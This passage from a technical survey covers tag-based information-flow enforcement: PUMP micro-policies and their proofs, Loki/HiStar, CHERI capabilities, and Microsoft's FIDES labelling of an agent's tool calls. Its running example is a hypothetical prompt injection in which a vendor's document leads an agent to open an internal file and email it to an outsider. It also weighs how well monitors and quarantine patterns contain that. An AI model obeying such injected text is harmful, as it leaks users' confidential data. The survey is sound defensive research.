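The proof covers each instruction in turn. Suppose the symbolic machine performs an addition. The add rule has an output only when both numbers have the tag Data, so both match ordinary words on the abstract machine. The abstract machine can therefore add them too, and the results match. If either number is sealed, the symbolic machine takes no step, so there is nothing to prove.

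The lower machine therefore always stops on a violation. If it continued, the abstract machine would need a matching step, and the designer left that step out.

The reverse does not follow, because the lower machine may also stop when it need not. The abstract sealing machine has unlimited keys, while an implementation that Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues describe has 28 bits for the key number, so it must halt after about 268 million keys even if the program has not violated the policy. Even a machine that never ran an instruction would satisfy backward refinement. The researchers recommend testing that the lower machines still run harmless programs. A proof of this form would also not detect over-tainting in an agent monitor, which is the same kind of failure.

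Sometimes a policy must forbid a harmless operation to make the proof possible. On the abstract machine for memory safety, pointers to different blocks of memory are never equal. In real memory, a pointer that has run past the end of one block can hold the same number as a pointer into the next. A transfer function can block a comparison but cannot correct its result, so the policy forbids comparing pointers to different blocks. A program that needs the comparison would have to call a monitor service.

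### The four verified policies

Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues proved backward refinement from the symbolic to the abstract machine for four policies. The Coq development has about 17,700 lines, of which 4,800 are shared by all four.

| Policy | What the tags record | What the machine stops | Lines specific to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Whether a word is data, a key or sealed | Use of a sealed word without its key | 1,200 |
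| Compartments | Which part of the program owns a memory word, and which other parts may write or jump to it | Writes and jumps between parts without permission | 4,900 |
| Control-flow integrity | Whether a word is code, and its address if a computed jump starts or ends there | Jumps outside a fixed list, changes to code, and running data as code | 4,700 |
| Memory safety | The "colour" of the block that a pointer or memory word belongs to | Use of a block beyond its end or after the program has released it | 1,900 |

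The control-flow policy uses a tag to record where a jump came from. When a program jumps, the transfer function receives the tag on the jump instruction but not the tag on the destination, so it cannot yet check whether the jump is legal. The jump rule therefore puts the jump's own address into the program counter's tag. The rule for the next instruction checks that address and the instruction's own location against the list of allowed jumps, and stops the machine if the pair is not on it. This catches the violation one step late, but before it has any external effect. The proof holds even against an attacker who can change any data in memory at any time, as long as the attacker cannot change code, tags or the program counter.

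### Protecting the monitor with its own tags

On the concrete machine, the transfer function and its records sit in ordinary memory, where a user's program might try to change them. The earlier PUMP design used separate hardware protection to prevent this, but Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues showed that tags are enough to protect that memory.

They reserve a tag called Monitor for all the monitor's code and data. The rule cache starts with one permanent rule for each kind of instruction, which lets it run when both the program counter and the instruction have this tag. User programs never have it on their program counter. If one tries to overwrite part of the transfer function, the following happens:

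1. The processor collects the input tags. One of them is Monitor, from the word that the program is trying to overwrite.
2. The rule cache has no matching rule, so the processor calls the miss handler.
3. The handler finds the Monitor tag among the inputs and halts the machine before it consults the policy.

An attempt to read the monitor's data fails in the same way. The handler also halts the machine if a user program tries any of the four special instructions that read tags, write tags, install rules or return from the handler. A user program can enter the monitor only at a service's starting point, which has its own kind of tag.

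A general proof connects the symbolic machine to the concrete one for any policy, but it depends on three assumptions about the machine code that the policy's designer supplies. The miss handler must resume the program only when the transfer function allows the instruction, and must then install the right rule. Each service must do what its symbolic version does. Nothing a user program writes in its own memory may disturb the monitor's records. Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues did not prove these assumptions for their four policies. They wrote and tested the code for sealing, but left verifying such code for later. A bug in a handler could still break a policy whose rules are correct.

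### The earlier proof of noninterference

An earlier project had already closed this gap for one policy. Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues proved noninterference for a simplified model of SAFE, the experimental computer that led to the PUMP, and their proof includes the miss handler's machine code. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes the micro-policy method as extending this work from one policy to many.

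Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues used a generator to produce the handler's machine code from a table of rules like the one above, instead of writing it by hand. The designer fills in the table using a small language that can only join and compare tags. The researchers proved the generator correct for every table, as long as the designer also supplies correct code for joining and comparing the chosen labels.

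The rest of the argument starts with two runs of a program on the abstract machine, with the same public inputs and different secrets. While the program counter's tag is public, both runs execute the same instructions and hold the same public data. After a branch on a secret, the runs may execute different instructions, but the store rule keeps both from changing public memory. If the branch happened inside a function, both runs eventually return to the same place. The return restores the tag the program counter had at the call, and both runs execute the same instructions again.

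This also limits label creep. If the budget program made its comparison inside a function, it could write public data again after the function returned, though it still could not write the outcome of the comparison to public memory.

The researchers then used refinement to prove the same property for the concrete machine. Refinement does not preserve every version of noninterference. For example, a specification might allow a program to print either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. An implementation that prints 0 for some secrets and 1 for others satisfies that specification but leaks information about the secret. Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues ruled this out with a stronger definition of noninterference that leaves very little room for such choices. They also proved refinement in the other direction, so their concrete machine does not stop when the abstract one would continue.

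An extended version of the model adds memory allocation and labels made of sets of people or programs, stored as records that the tags point to. Both versions are simpler than a real computer, with one thread of execution, no interaction between processes, and a rule cache that holds a single rule. The theorem compares only the outputs that an observer can see, so it does not cover what someone learns from whether a program finishes, as when the vendor sees the budget program fail. It also does not cover what someone learns from timing. On a real PUMP, a miss in the rule cache causes a delay, and whether a miss occurs depends on the tags.

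### Tagged C

Rules about machine instructions are awkward to write for real software because the compiler determines which instructions each line of code becomes, and information about function arguments and data types is mostly lost in compilation. *Flexible Runtime Security Enforcement with Tagged C* (Anderson, Naaktgeboren and Tolmach) describes a system that lets developers write the rules for source code in C, the language of most operating systems. It defines 26 kinds of tag rule, each for an event such as a function call, an addition or a branch. A complete policy fits into about 70 lines.

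In the first example, a function receives a secret passkey, adds 5 to it and passes the sum to `printi`, which prints numbers on an insecure channel. The addition rule tags the sum as secret. The rule for passing an argument receives the argument's tag and the name of the function being called, so the policy can refuse secret arguments to `printi` and allow them elsewhere.

This is a useful step towards controlling an agent's actions. A policy could likewise refuse secret arguments to a C function that sends email. But it could not make an exception for the user's own address unless something else had already tagged that address, because the rules can inspect tags and names but not the contents of variables.

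Source code offers another way to limit label creep. When a program branches on a secret, the branch rule adds a marker to the program counter's tag. The marker identifies the point where the two paths meet again, and another rule removes it when the program reaches that point. The tag counts as secret only while it contains at least one marker. In the budget program the paths meet at line 6, so any instructions after it could write public data. A monitor with access only to machine instructions would need the compiler to supply the locations of these points.

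Even C code lacks some information that a policy might need. Programs usually get memory by calling `malloc`, which receives a size but not the type of object the memory will hold. A policy therefore cannot give new memory a precise type tag.

When Anderson, Naaktgeboren and Tolmach published the design, they had a formal definition of the language and an interpreter for testing policies. They were still working on a compiler for PUMP-like hardware and had not yet proved their example policies correct. A compiler would add another step to the proof, because it would have to translate both the policy and the program faithfully.

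### Compartments from source code to flat memory

*Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu, 2026) proves that link for one policy and a simple language. Programs in this language consist of compartments that may call each other only through declared interfaces. Abate and colleagues published a secure compiler for it in 2018, but their proof only went as far as an idealised machine with compartments built in. They also wrote a version that enforced the compartments with tags, but did not verify it.

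The tag policy gives each memory word the colour of the compartment that owns it, and a compartment can read and write only data of its own colour. The policy also protects returns from one compartment to another. Suppose the program is three calls deep when the compartment that reads documents calls the one that formats text:

1. The call rule checks that the interface allows the call. It raises the level in the program counter's tag from 3 to 4 and gives the return address the tag "Ret 3".
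2. If the formatting code moves the return address to another place, the policy moves the tag with it and removes it from the old place, so only one valid copy exists.
3. The return rule checks that the level is exactly one above the number in the tag. It lowers the level to 3 and cancels the tag, so no code can use the same return address twice.

The theorem covers compartments that an attacker takes over while the program runs. Compartments written in the source language could have done anything the attacker makes these compartments do, through the same interfaces. This holds unless the protected part of the program has itself made an error whose behaviour the language leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. The attacker is therefore confined to the interfaces but can use everything they allow. For example, if the document reader may call the code that sends email, an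 attacker who takes over the document reader can call that code too.

The older proof method failed on realistic memory because it required compartments to learn about each other only through calls and returns. In flat memory, where code and data share one range of addresses, a compartment can read another's code. It can also tell whether another compartment allocated memory during a call by comparing the addresses of its own allocations before and after. Schlosser and colleagues handle the first problem in the proof, by showing that reading another compartment's code matters only in parts of the program that the argument later discards. They handle the second by changing the system to give each compartment its own region of memory.

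They wrote most of the proof by hand and later used the language model Claude Opus for auxiliary results, such as facts about machine arithmetic. If models can take over more of this work, the thousands of lines of proof that each policy needs may become less of an obstacle.

The result assumes that programs stay within the machine's capacity, since the source language has unlimited integers and the machine has 32-bit words. It does not guarantee that a compartment's data or code stays confidential. It also does not cover the machine code of a miss handler, because the monitor is treated as part of the machine's definition.

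### What the proofs leave open

These proofs cover each policy only as its designer wrote it. The 2015 compartment policy, for example, restricts writes and jumps but lets every compartment read all the program's memory. Its proof is sound, but the policy would not help keep the internal file from an untrusted part of the program.

Proving two policies separately does not settle how they should behave together. For example, when `unseal` opens a word, it replaces the word's tag with Data. If a taint policy runs alongside, the designer has to decide whether the word keeps its taint. Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues report that some policies are known to combine sensibly but that the general case is unclear.

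Their machine is also simpler than any processor on sale. It has one core, no interrupts and an unlimited rule cache, and they did not model an operating system. An agent runs on a computer with the features they left out, and any of these could give data a path the rules do not cover.

The hardest assumption to check may be that the initial tags are correct. In the control-flow policy, the compiler would normally supply the list of legal jumps, and the program that loads the code would have to add or check the code's tags. The proof covers only what happens after both have finished. Noninterference also depends on the initial tags, because it compares runs that differ only in data tagged as secret. If someone mistakenly tags the budget as public, a run with a budget of 600 and a run with a budget of 800 differ in public data. The theorem then doesn't require their outputs to match, so the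 program can send the budget to the vendor without breaking a rule.

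## Loki and CHERI, two narrower uses of memory tags

Loki, an experimental processor from 2008, takes its initial tags from labels that the operating system already keeps on its files and processes. It uses these tags only to control access to memory. CHERI, a set of processor extensions from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, uses tags even more narrowly, to show whether a pointer is genuine. The PUMP can pass taint from the inputs of a calculation to its result, but neither of these designs does.

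### Labels in HiStar

A social network may want to show a profile only to the user's friends. An ordinary operating system works with accounts and files, and a processor works with memory addresses, so neither can express that rule. The application has to enforce it, and a bug anywhere in the application can break it. *Hardware Enforcement of Application Security Policies Using Tagged Memory* (Zeldovich, Kannan and colleagues, 2008) suggests stating such policies as limits on where data may go, because an operating system and a processor can both enforce such limits.

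Loki was built to run a version of HiStar, a research operating system that already worked this way. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory and devices. HiStar's kernel gives every object it manages a label, which is a set of categories. One category might stand for a user's private files and another for the memory of a single process.

Each thread (a sequence of instructions running inside a process) also has a label, which records what the thread may have seen. To read secret data, a thread must first add the data's category to its label, and it can add only categories listed in its clearance. After that, it can't remove the category or change any object that lacks it. A thread that owns a category is exempt from that category's restrictions, so it can declassify the data.

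### From labels to word tags

On an ordinary processor, these rules are only as reliable as the kernel. Zeldovich and colleagues moved part of the enforcement into hardware called Loki and named the modified system LoStar. Loki attaches a 32-bit tag to every 32-bit word of physical memory. A small trusted program, the security monitor, translates each object's label into a tag and puts it on the memory holding the object. The tag is the address of the label's record, an arrangement the PUMP later used.

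The processor also has a permissions cache, which lists the tags that the running code may read, write or execute. When a program reads a word, the following happens:

1. The processor finds the word's tag.
2. It looks up the tag in the permissions cache.
3. If the entry allows reading, the program continues.
4. If the entry is missing or forbids reading, the processor switches to the security monitor. The monitor either adds the missing entry or stops the offending code.

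Writes and instruction fetches go through the same check.

Loki doesn't tag registers, so if a thread reads a secret budget and adds 1 to it, the sum has no tag while it is in a register. But the thread's label already includes the budget's category, so the thread can store the sum only in memory that has that category too. This also prevents the implicit flow in the budget program from the previous section, because a thread that has read the budget cannot write to the public word `reply`, whichever way the comparison goes. The disadvantage is label creep, in which a thread's label gains categories as it reads more secret data, leaving fewer places it can write.

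Most pages of memory need only one tag, but the kernel's records need finer ones. For example, the kernel must be able to read an object's label without changing it, while it can write to other fields next to it. The security monitor also protects the table that links each object's ID number to its place in memory. A policy might concern a particular file, but the processor handles only words of memory, so an attacker who could change the link could apply the right rule to the wrong file. HiStar makes this link fairly easy to protect because it never reuses an ID. A Unix file name, by contrast, passes through many layers of kernel code before it leads to any data.

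### When an attacker controls the kernel

LoStar's kernel can manage page tables and use most of the processor's privileged instructions, but it cannot change tags or permissions directly. When it runs for a thread, it has only that thread's permissions. An attacker who takes over the kernel through one process therefore cannot simply read the memory of every other process.

Zeldovich and colleagues give the example of a web server that puts a different label on each user's data. If a malicious web application takes over the kernel, it can leak the data of users who run that application, but everyone else's data stays protected.

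The protection is weaker when two processes cooperate. The hardware stops a process from reading secrets it has no access to, and it stops a process that has read secrets from writing to public memory. But two malicious processes can signal to each other through their use of shared resources, such as memory. HiStar's kernel interface is designed to prevent this, so this defence fails if an attacker controls the kernel.

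LoStar also doesn't guarantee that programs keep running, because a compromised kernel can stop scheduling other processes or halt the machine. Most of the device-handling code remains inside the trusted monitor, partly because a disk holds data with many different labels.

### What the Loki prototype cost

Zeldovich and colleagues built Loki by modifying Leon, an open-source 32-bit processor, and ran it on an FPGA at 65 MHz. They compared LoStar on Loki with the original HiStar on an unmodified Leon:

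| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trusted code | 5,200 lines, down from 11,600 |
| Logic elements on the FPGA | 19% more |
| Memory blocks on the FPGA | 5% more |
| Running time, eight test programs | 0% to 4% longer |
| Running time without page-level tags | Up to 55% longer |

The last row shows why Loki lets one tag cover a whole page. When the system gives a page to a new process, it can change a single tag instead of one for every word. A page with a single tag needs about 0.1 per cent extra memory, while a page with word tags needs as much memory for tags as for data. The share of pages that needed word tags ranged from 3 to 65 per cent across the test programs, and was highest in programs that created many processes or small files.

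No test program used more than 30 different tags at a time, so a cache with 32 entries was enough. Loki needs only one permission for each tag the running code uses, while the PUMP may need a separate rule for each combination of tags.

Reducing the trusted code makes the system easier to check, but Zeldovich and colleagues had no formal proof that it was secure. They relied on inspecting the design and code by hand.

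### An agent on LoStar

LoStar is much older than today's AI agents, but its rules can be worked through for the vendor example. Suppose that the internal file has a category called `internal`, that the vendor's document and the outgoing mail have no category, and that one thread runs the whole agent. Its permissions change when it opens the internal file:

| Memory | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
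| Vendor's document | Read and write | Read |
| Internal file | None | Read and write |
| Outgoing mail | Read and write | Read |

At v4 the thread adds `internal` to its label. At v6 it tries to write the email, but the monitor stops it because the permissions cache has no entry that allows the write. The secret does not leak, but the thread also can no longer email the summary to the user.

A developer could avoid this by dividing the agent into separate processes. One process reads the vendor's document, writes the summary and sends it, and has no clearance for `internal`. If the injected instruction tells this process to open the internal file, the attempt fails at v4 and the user still gets the summary. The instruction could still make the process email an outsider, but the email could contain only what the process had seen, such as the vendor's document. A second process works with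 internal files and cannot send email.

Some tasks can't be divided this way. If the user wants to compare the vendor's quote with an internal budget and send the vendor a reply, one process must see both the quote and the budget. A trusted process that owns `internal` would then have to decide what to release and to whom. The same issue arises if the language model runs on a remote server, since any internal text in its context has to leave the machine.

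### Pointers with built-in limits

An ordinary pointer is just a number, and if a bug changes it, the program may read or overwrite memory unrelated to its task. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes a processor that replaces these pointers with capabilities, which carry limits on their use. DARPA's CRASH programme, which led to the PUMP, also paid for some of this work.

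On a 64-bit machine a capability takes up 128 bits, or two words. It contains:

- the address
- the bounds, which are the lowest and highest addresses it may reach
- the permissions, such as whether it can read, write or run what is there
- an object type, which shows whether the capability is sealed.

The processor also keeps a one-bit validity tag for every 128 bits of memory, in a place that programs cannot address. The tag is 1 if those 128 bits hold a genuine capability and 0 otherwise. These tags take up less than 1 per cent of memory, far less than the PUMP's. But the pointers double in size, and they would quadruple if the processor did not compress the bounds.

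A program can make a new capability only from an existing one, and ordinary instructions can never give the new one wider bounds or more permissions. Suppose the vendor's 4,000-byte document occupies addresses 10,000 to 13,999. The agent gives its document parser, which extracts the text, a capability to read exactly that range.

| What the parser tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read address 12,000 | Allowed |
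| Make a capability for 10,800 to 11,199 | Allowed, because the range is smaller |
| Write to address 12,000 | Refused, because the capability only permits reading |
| Read address 14,000 | Refused, because it is out of bounds |
| Extend the bounds to 15,999 | Fails to produce a valid capability |
| Overwrite part of a stored capability with ordinary data | The processor sets the tag to 0, so the capability no longer works |

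When the machine starts, the first software to run receives capabilities for all of memory. It passes narrower ones to the operating system, which passes still narrower ones to each application. Whatever code a program runs, it cannot increase the set of capabilities it can reach until it hands control to another part of the system. Watson and colleagues call this property reachable capability monotonicity.

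That handover uses sealing, which locks a capability much as the sealing policy in the previous section locks a number. To enter another compartment, a program can present two sealed capabilities with the same object type, one for the compartment's code and one for its data. The processor unseals both and jumps to the code. The compartment can then use data that its caller could not reach, and the caller cannot choose where in the compartment's code execution starts.

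### Pointer provenance and data provenance

Watson and colleagues use the term "provenance validity" for the rule that capabilities come only from other capabilities. In a presentation for the chip designer Arm, Grisenthwaite (2022) lists strong provenance of capabilities among the benefits of the tag bit. In both cases, provenance means how a pointer came to exist. A valid tag shows that a program derived the pointer from another valid one, within the rules, but not where the data at that address came from.

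The difference is clear when CHERI's tags are set beside those of a taint policy:

| Item in memory | CHERI tag | Taint policy's tag |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the vendor's document | 1 | Trusted, public |
| Text of the vendor's document | 0 | Untrusted, public |
| User's request | 0 | Trusted, public |
| Text of the internal file | 0 | Trusted, secret |

All three pieces of text have a CHERI tag of 0 because none of them is a pointer. If the program copies a sentence from the vendor's document into the user's request, the tag on that memory stays 0, whereas a taint policy would mark the copied words as untrusted.

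A CHERI tag doesn't show which allocated block of memory a pointer originally referred to. This is a problem when a program releases a block but keeps a pointer to it. If the system later puts the internal file in the same place, the old pointer is still valid and the program can use it to read the file. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) explains that CHERI systems usually prevent this by not reusing released memory until a search has found every old pointer to it and cleared that pointer's tag. The search slows programs down and keeps the released memory unavailable until it finishes.

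PICASSO instead gives each capability a colour that links it to its allocation. The hardware keeps a table of valid colours, so it can disable every old pointer to a block at once. Gülmez and colleagues tested PICASSO on more than 2,800 standard cases of misused memory, and it caught the errors without false alarms. It slowed SPEC programs by about 5 per cent on average. They call the technique provenance tracking too, but it concerns pointers and the blocks they belong to.

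### Arm's four-bit tags

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension matches pointers to memory blocks as the PUMP's memory-safety policy does, but with four-bit tags. When a program frees a block, the system can change the block's tag so that the old pointer no longer matches.

Four bits allow only 16 values, so the system soon has to reuse them. If it chooses tags at random, an old pointer has about a one in 16 chance of matching a new block. The check finds many errors but is not guaranteed to find any particular one. RISC-V International, which maintains an open processor standard, contrasts this in its draft specification with CHERI, which does not depend on short random numbers that an attacker might learn or guess.

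Arm's tags would not help to trace the vendor's text either, because a tag belongs to a block of memory and does not move with the block's contents. If the program copies a sentence from one block to another, the copy has the second block's tag.

### What the CHERI proofs cover

Watson and colleagues wrote a precise model of a CHERI processor's instructions and used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that code cannot increase its own authority. The proof covers execution only until the code hands control to another compartment. Real programs switch compartments all the time, so a proof about compartments also has to cover what happens after the switch.

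*Morello-Cerise* does this for Morello, a prototype processor that Arm built to test CHERI. The proof shows that an example of a protected component stays protected whatever code runs around it. It uses a full-scale model of Morello's instruction set, whereas earlier proofs of this kind used highly simplified machines. The model is sequential, so the proof does not cover programs that run on several cores at once.

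In *Griotte*, Rousseau, Georges and colleagues (2026) studied CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded devices. Each CHERIoT compartment starts with access only to its own code and data. When one compartment calls another, a trusted routine of about 150 lines, called the switcher, changes the available capabilities and clears temporary data. Rousseau and colleagues proved that their version of the switcher does this correctly, and checked the proof in Rocq.

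In one of their examples, a trusted compartment lends one piece of memory to an unknown compartment B and another to an unknown compartment C. They proved that neither can change the memory lent to the other. The proof assumes that B and C cannot call each other, because otherwise B could pass its access to C. In another example, a compartment lends memory for a single call, and the borrower cannot keep access after the call returns. An agent could lend memory this way to stop its document parser from accessing one customer's file while it processes the next.

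Rousseau and colleagues used an idealised machine, so their result is further from real hardware than *Morello-Cerise*, though it covers more kinds of interaction between compartments. Both proofs concern access to memory. A compartment with permission to read a secret does not break a CHERI rule by copying it into memory it shares with another compartment.

### Chips available in 2026

The CHERI Alliance, the industry group that promotes the technology, classes only one item in its *CHERI Products* list as a chip, ICENI from the British company SCI Semiconductor. The first devices had arrived from the factory by March 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), a post by one of the company's founders. In September, Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported orders worth more than £2 million and new investment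 to increase production.

ICENI is a microcontroller, a small chip for embedded devices, that runs at up to 250 MHz. It might protect the controls of a machine that an agent operates, but an agent that reads documents and sends email normally runs on a larger processor with a full operating system.

Morello is closer to what such an agent needs. *CAPIO* (2025) lists four cores running at up to 2.5 GHz and 64 gigabytes of memory, enough for a complete Unix-like system. But Morello is a research prototype. CHERI Alliance's *Morello* says the boards are available on loan to organisations with suitable projects, and warns against using their speed alone to judge how much CHERI slows a processor. Codasip sells a design for a 64-bit CHERI processor and supplies it on an FPGA for evaluation. Developers can try CHERIoT on Sonata, an FPGA board that the Sunburst Project sells while stocks last.

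### A faulty parser and a forbidden email

The vendor's document could harm the agent in two ways. It might exploit a bug in the parser and take control of the agent's process, or it might contain an English instruction that the language model follows. CHERI is well suited to preventing the first. The agent can put the parser in its own compartment, with one capability to read the document and another to write the extracted text. An attacker who takes over the parser still cannot reach the internal file or the agent's email password.

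File-processing libraries have bugs of this kind. The Morello Project's *How Morello prevents buffer overreads* uses a real flaw in libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library, to show how the processor stops a program from reading past the end of its data.

*CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a language model discovered a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could give an attacker control of a machine. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, contains the same code. When a Cambridge researcher tried the first step of the attack on CheriBSD, the processor detected the bounds violation before it corrupted any memory.

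The result was a crash, which is much better than a takeover but still interrupts service. Davis suggests that compartments might eventually let only the faulty part fail, and says the CHERI team is working on this. Davis works for a company that develops CHERI, but the test fairly illustrates what bounds can do. As language models find more flaws in old code, protection that doesn't depend on finding each flaw first becomes more valuable.

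CHERI cannot stop the English instruction. The parser correctly returns the vendor's text, including the instruction. The model then outputs requests for the internal file and the email, and the agent's code carries out both using valid capabilities.

Watson and colleagues note that CHERI can help with the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with extensive powers misuses them on behalf of someone with fewer. For example, when an application asks the kernel to fill a buffer, the kernel can use the application's capability, which prevents it from writing past the buffer's end. An agent that obeys the vendor is also a confused deputy, but the vendor gives it only text, not a capability, and the agent uses the user's authority to open the file and send the email.

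At v6, the email to the outsider and an email to the user would use the same capabilities. They differ only in their text and address, which CHERI does not check. Loki could tell them apart if different processes sent them and only one had read the internal file. If one process read the file and then tried to send both emails, Loki would block both.

CHERI could still protect the software that makes the decision. A developer could put the code that checks recipients in its own compartment and give only that compartment a capability for sending data to the network. A compromised parser could then neither change the check nor bypass it to send data.

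## FIDES, which labels an agent's messages and tool results

Code that checks an email's recipient must also check where the contents came from and who may read them. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks this information in software. It labels an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and checks the labels before each call runs. These units are far larger than the machine words the PUMP handles, but much like the PUMP, FIDES combines the labels of an operation's inputs, then either refuses the operation or labels the result.

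### The planner, the tools and the datastore

Costa and colleagues model an agent as a planner, a language model, a set of tools and a datastore. The planner is ordinary code that manages the conversation. It receives the latest message and returns one of three actions:

- query the model, with a chosen list of messages and tools
- call a tool, with certain arguments
- finish, with an answer for the user.

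A loop carries out the action and passes the outcome back to the planner. The datastore represents everything the tools can read or change, such as files, mailboxes and bank accounts. A tool takes the datastore and some arguments, and returns a result and an updated datastore. For example, sending an email updates the recipient's mailbox.

A model's output gets the join of the labels of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped it. A tool's result gets the label

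label of the call ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of all data the tool may read

and anything the tool may change in the datastore gets this label too.

The rule for tools resembles a PUMP rule. The arguments correspond to an instruction's operands, the datastore to memory, and the call's label to the tag on the program counter, since that label records what influenced the decision to make the call. However, a processor can identify exactly which word an instruction reads, while FIDES depends on a developer to state what each tool may read and change. If the developer leaves out a source, the result does not get that source's label.

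### Policies on a tool call

FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy lets a consequential call, such as a bank payment, run only if the call has a trusted label. Its strict form also requires the arguments to be trusted. The permitted-flow policy lets a call send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Under the permitted-flow policy, an injection can still trigger an email, but only to people who could already read its contents. The trusted-action policy lets the agent release a secret in response to a trusted request. This is robust declassification, since an attacker's text cannot trigger the release.

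A developer can combine the two policies differently for each tool. In Costa and colleagues' tests, sending an email had to satisfy only one of the two, making a payment had to satisfy the trusted-action policy, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both.

### The vendor example with labels

The table below applies these rules to the vendor example, using the basic planner, which adds every result to the context. The labels now show who may read the data. "Anyone" replaces "public", and only "staff", which includes the user, may read the internal file.

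| Event | Its label | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0, v1: system message and request | (trusted, anyone) | (trusted, anyone) | None |
| v2: call to read the vendor's document | (trusted, anyone) | (trusted, anyone) | Allowed |
| v3: text of the document | (untrusted, anyone) | (untrusted, anyone) | None |
| v4: call to read the internal file | (untrusted, anyone) | (untrusted, anyone) | Allowed, because reading is not consequential |
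| v5: text of the internal file | (untrusted, staff) | (untrusted, staff) | None |
| v6: call to email the outsider | (untrusted, staff) | (untrusted, staff) | Refused |

The file was trusted in the datastore, but the result at v5 is untrusted because untrusted text led the agent to open the file. At v6 the email fails both policies because the recipient is not on the staff and the call comes from an untrusted context.

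An email to the user would still go through, because the user may read everything in the context. Loki would have blocked both emails, but FIDES can distinguish them because its policy compares the address on the email with who may read the data.

Even so, the context is over-tainted. After v3 the agent cannot make a payment, and after v5 it cannot even send the vendor an acknowledgement.

### Hiding text from the main model

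FIDES avoids much of this over-tainting by keeping untrusted text out of the context. It adapts a pattern for assistants with access to private data and tools, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

When a tool result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. It checks structured results field by field, so the model might see an email's date but not its body. The model then has three ways to use the variable:

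1. It can pass the name to a tool. FIDES substitutes the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label.
2. It can use `query_llm` to ask the quarantined model a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable.
3. It can use `inspect` to read the contents itself, which raises the context's label.

With variables, the vendor example needs only three calls:

| Call | Label of the result | What the main model sees | Context afterwards |
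|---|---|---|---|
| Read the vendor's document | (untrusted, anyone) | `#doc` | (trusted, anyone) |
| Ask the quarantined model to summarise `#doc` | (untrusted, anyone) | `#summary` | (trusted, anyone) |
| Email `#summary` to the user | (untrusted, anyone) | `#receipt` | (trusted, anyone) |

The injected instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot open the internal file or send anything. The user gets the summary, and the context stays trusted, so the agent can go on to other work. The email passes because the main model chose the call and the address in a trusted context, and the policy allows an untrusted body.

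The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave it empty. A stricter policy could block untrusted text in the body, but it would also block every accurate summary of the vendor's document.

### Type labels and the influence of an answer

In some tasks, the main model needs information from the document to choose its next step. For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event if the vendor's document gives a delivery date.

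As in the earlier delivery-date example, the main model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and inspect only the answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

FIDES can record the format of each answer in a type label. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry, with yes/no answers at the bottom, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating anything outside a given format, ensures that the answer matches its label. A policy can then let an untrusted yes/no answer influence a consequential call while refusing untrusted free text. This exception is a form of endorsement, and a similar exception for secret data would be a form of declassification.

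An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. *L3M* (2026) describes a quarantined reader that must choose one of three words, which limits a page's influence to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per call. A 100-character answer made of lower-case letters and spaces has 27¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 475 bits. That is enough for the vendor to name a file and an address, whereas one bit only lets the vendor choose between two steps that the main model has already considered.

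However, the number of bits in an answer does not measure how much harm it can do. One bit that decides whether to pay an invoice may matter more than a page of text in a summary. The type also does not record how influence adds up over several questions. Ten yes/no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, but the join of two yes/no labels is still a yes/no label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its labelled inputs, which might address this.

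The join causes another difficulty. If the context contains trusted free text and the model inspects an untrusted yes/no answer, then

(trusted, free text) ⊔ (untrusted, yes/no) = (untrusted, free text).

A context that contains the whole injection also gets this label. To preserve the distinction, a developer would have to give trusted text the lowest type, so that the type describes only the untrusted part.

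### Explicit secrecy

For confidentiality, FIDES aims for a property called explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed it in *Explicit Secrecy* to define what taint tracking guarantees, which had been unclear despite the many taint trackers in use.

Explicit secrecy takes the steps of one run and considers their effect on different secrets. Let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on the datastore. For any two datastores *d₁* and *d₂*,

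if *d₁* and *d₂* have the same public data, then *g*(*d₁*) and *g*(*d₂*) have the same public data.

Noninterference is stronger because it accounts for the agent choosing different steps for different secrets. In the budget example, the vendor has quoted 700, and the user asks the agent to accept by sending back the vendor's own terms, but only if the quote is within the secret budget. The terms are in a variable that anyone may read. The agent inspects the budget, which is 800, and emails the terms to the vendor.

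The permitted-flow policy allows this email because it checks the label on the terms, not the label on the decision to send them. Explicit secrecy also holds, because the same steps run with a budget of 600 would send the same terms. But an agent that actually had a budget of 600 would send nothing, so the vendor learns from the email that the budget is at least 700. Noninterference rules out this leak. Explicit secrecy would forbid the agent from writing the budget in the email, because the same steps would then send 800 with one budget and 600 with the other.

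Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they considered noninterference too restrictive for agents. FIDES can also enforce safety properties, which a monitor upholds by stopping a run before a forbidden step, such as making a payment from an untrusted context. Its guarantees do not cover what an observer might learn from timing or the size of network messages.

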